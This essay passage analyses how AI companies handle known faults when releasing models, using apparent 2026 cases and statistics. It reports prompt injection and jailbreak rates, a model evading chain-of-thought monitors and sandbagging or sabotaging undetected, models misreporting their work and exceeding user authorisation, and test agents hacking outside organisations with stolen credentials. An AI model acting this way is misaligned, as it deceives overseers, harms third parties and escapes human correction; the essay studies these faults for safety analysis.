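One of these faults is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23 percent before, but still failed on about 1 in 480. A second fault is vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 percent.

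These rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter the faults, because OpenAI deliberately makes many of its tests difficult and runs the system card's jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the finished product. But attackers can try repeatedly. If every injection had an independent 0.21 percent chance of working, an attacker who made 1000 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In another OpenAI jailbreak test, the attacker gets n attempts and can adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

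One fault was worse in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

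OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because the model seemed less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence of better behaviour, but the flags only cover misbehaviour that was noticed. If Astra also hid its misbehaviour better, the real improvement would be smaller than the drop in flags. OpenAI's evidence of hiding comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to hide, so we don't know whether Astra hid misbehaviour in the simulation.

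In another test, models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. By the rule of three, a model that made no such attempt in 100 runs could still have a true rate of almost 3 percent. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly.

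System cards sometimes report an ordinary deferred bug. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (11 December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, reports that the Instant version resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. Some of the apparent failures were grading errors. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline in resistance to some requests about illicit activities, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates.

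But a system card is less useful to customers than Debian's list of bugs. A customer who reads about prompt injection can't tell which web page will compromise Astra, so she can only limit what the model can access.

### One Astra released and another shelved

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the most powerful cybersecurity features. OpenAI warned other users that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

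Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

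OpenAI released a model that can break into well-protected systems but held back GPT-6.1, which oversteps its instructions. Most customers don't need help with cyberattacks, so OpenAI could restrict that skill and sell the rest. An agent can overstep its instructions during any task, even tidying a customer's files, so OpenAI had no single feature to turn off. OpenAI also lost relatively little by shelving GPT-6.1, because customers could keep using GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't explained the two decisions this way, but these reasons would justify both.

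OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI admits faults in the model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was better at evading the monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

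GPT-6.2 shipped with a reporting fault similar to one that had helped stop GPT-6.1 seven weeks earlier. Both decisions could be right if the fault had become rarer or less serious. But then OpenAI's criterion allows some misleading reports, and the company itself decides how many are acceptable.

### Harm during testing

A release decision can't prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring. New models must now pass alignment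 tests before OpenAI's own staff can use them widely.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into companies during cybersecurity tests.

If each of Anthropic's three incidents came from a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000 runs. A preliminary trial of a few thousand runs would probably have produced no incidents. Running more tests on ordinary software mostly just finds more bugs, but with an agent that can reach the internet, it also gives the agent more chances to do damage.

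METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing a powerful AI model just before its release can be too late. By then, somebody could have stolen the model, or employees could have misused it. The model could also have pursued goals that nobody intended while the company was training it or using it internally. Testing just before release makes more sense for products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars or toys.

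METR therefore wants companies to predict dangerous capabilities before they train a model, and to test for them before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends that companies improve security, monitor internal use, and tell the public about dangerous models, including unreleased ones. METR still considers tests before release necessary. Early tests can't replace them, because further training changes the model and makes those tests less relevant, as a bug fix does with earlier tests of a program.

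METR also points out that these activities differ in how easily a company can reverse them. If a company stops offering a model, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service, and if its staff stop using it, the risks from internal use end too. But once a model has been trained, somebody can steal its weights, even if nobody ever uses the model again.

This is a reason to delay training as well as release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. It is using the six weeks to move employees to safety work and set up better systems for protecting model weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. He might extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson,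 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Less time for outside testers

Companies often invite outside organisations to test a model before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some of these testers complain that they now get much less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often have to share one connection to the model that accepts a limited number of requests.

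Suppose such a connection accepts 10,000 requests a day and five groups share it equally. In three days, each group can run 6,000 tests. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 2,000. In three weeks, each group could run 42,000 tests, and if none failed, the bound would fall to 1 in 14,000. The groups would also have more time to think of better tests, which probably matters more.

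Good tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a customer had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious flaws that nobody had published. Each flaw might cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a benchmark would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blames most of these problems on companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". Testers have an interest in getting more time and money, but their concern is reasonable because a tester who can lose her access has a reason to be less critical in public.

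On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings in testers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The testers work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should give them better access, though they are still there at OpenAI's invitation.

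### Sink's four questions for a model

Eric Sink asks how severe a bug is, how often it occurs, and how much effort and risk a fix would involve. The same questions apply to AI models, but the answers are often less certain.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Cyberattacks with GPT-6 Astra | Overstepping by GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is it? | Usually mild, but dangerous for some users | Potentially very serious | Depends on what the agent can access |
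| How often does it happen? | Often enough to notice within days | Rarely in ordinary use, but attackers will try | More often than with its predecessor |
| How much work is the fix? | About a day to restore the old version | Weeks of work on safeguards | Seven weeks until a successor shipped |
| What could the fix break? | Little, because OpenAI knew the old version | Legitimate work that the safeguards interrupt | The model's persistence with difficult tasks |

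The last question is especially hard for a model, because retraining can make other faults worse. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task, but worse at staying within its limits. The same change may have caused both, because an agent that tries harder to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI had not yet established the cause.

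A company can also put a filter around the model, which doesn't change the model's weights but causes false alarms. If customers run 10 million legitimate tasks a day and the filter wrongly stops 1 in 1,000, it will stop 10,000 a day. The company can make the filter less sensitive, but then more attacks will get through.

Rollback is often the best quick fix for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company already knows the old version's faults. But it can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice, and an attacker will still know about any flaw the model found for him.

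A company can't roll back a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed such a model for the second time that summer to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model in August.

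A fault in published model weights is worse than one in the mobile phone software that Sink's team couldn't repair after release. Most phone owners would have welcomed a repair, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the faulty version even if the company publishes a better one, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The filters on the company's computers don't affect that copy. Publishing weights has benefits, such as letting researchers study the model, but the company should be much more confident that a model has no severe faults before publishing its weights.

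### Learning from users, and harm that can't be undone

The best argument for releasing an imperfect model is that some faults appear only in use. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything". It also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous in these conversations than in requests for code, and no laboratory test could have shown how common these conversations had become.

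A staged release can limit how many people a fault affects, but only if the company recognises the fault when it appears. If OpenAI had first given the GPT-4o update to 1 percent of its users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million, which is still more than enough to reveal a common fault. OpenAI did try the update on a small number of users, but the results looked positive because OpenAI measured the wrong thing.

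A staged release also helps much less if a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a model contributes to a disaster once in every 10 million uses, and the first stage covers a million uses. There is about a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong in that stage, in which case the company expands the release. If the model then reaches 100 million uses, the company should expect about ten disasters. If the fault appears in the first stage, the company learns about it from a disaster. For harms like this, the company needs good evidence of safety before it releases the model to anyone, and should hold the model back if it can't get it.

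Releasing a model only to a small group of vetted customers can reduce this risk. OpenAI did this on 5 November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. If defenders repair such flaws before attackers get a similar model, a limited release can make a later, wider one safer. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because immunity can't be distributed to everyone the way a software fix can.

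Vetting also makes the first stage less informative. If 1000 approved security researchers use the model for a month without misusing it, the company learns very little about what criminals would do with it, because it chose researchers who were unlikely to misuse it.
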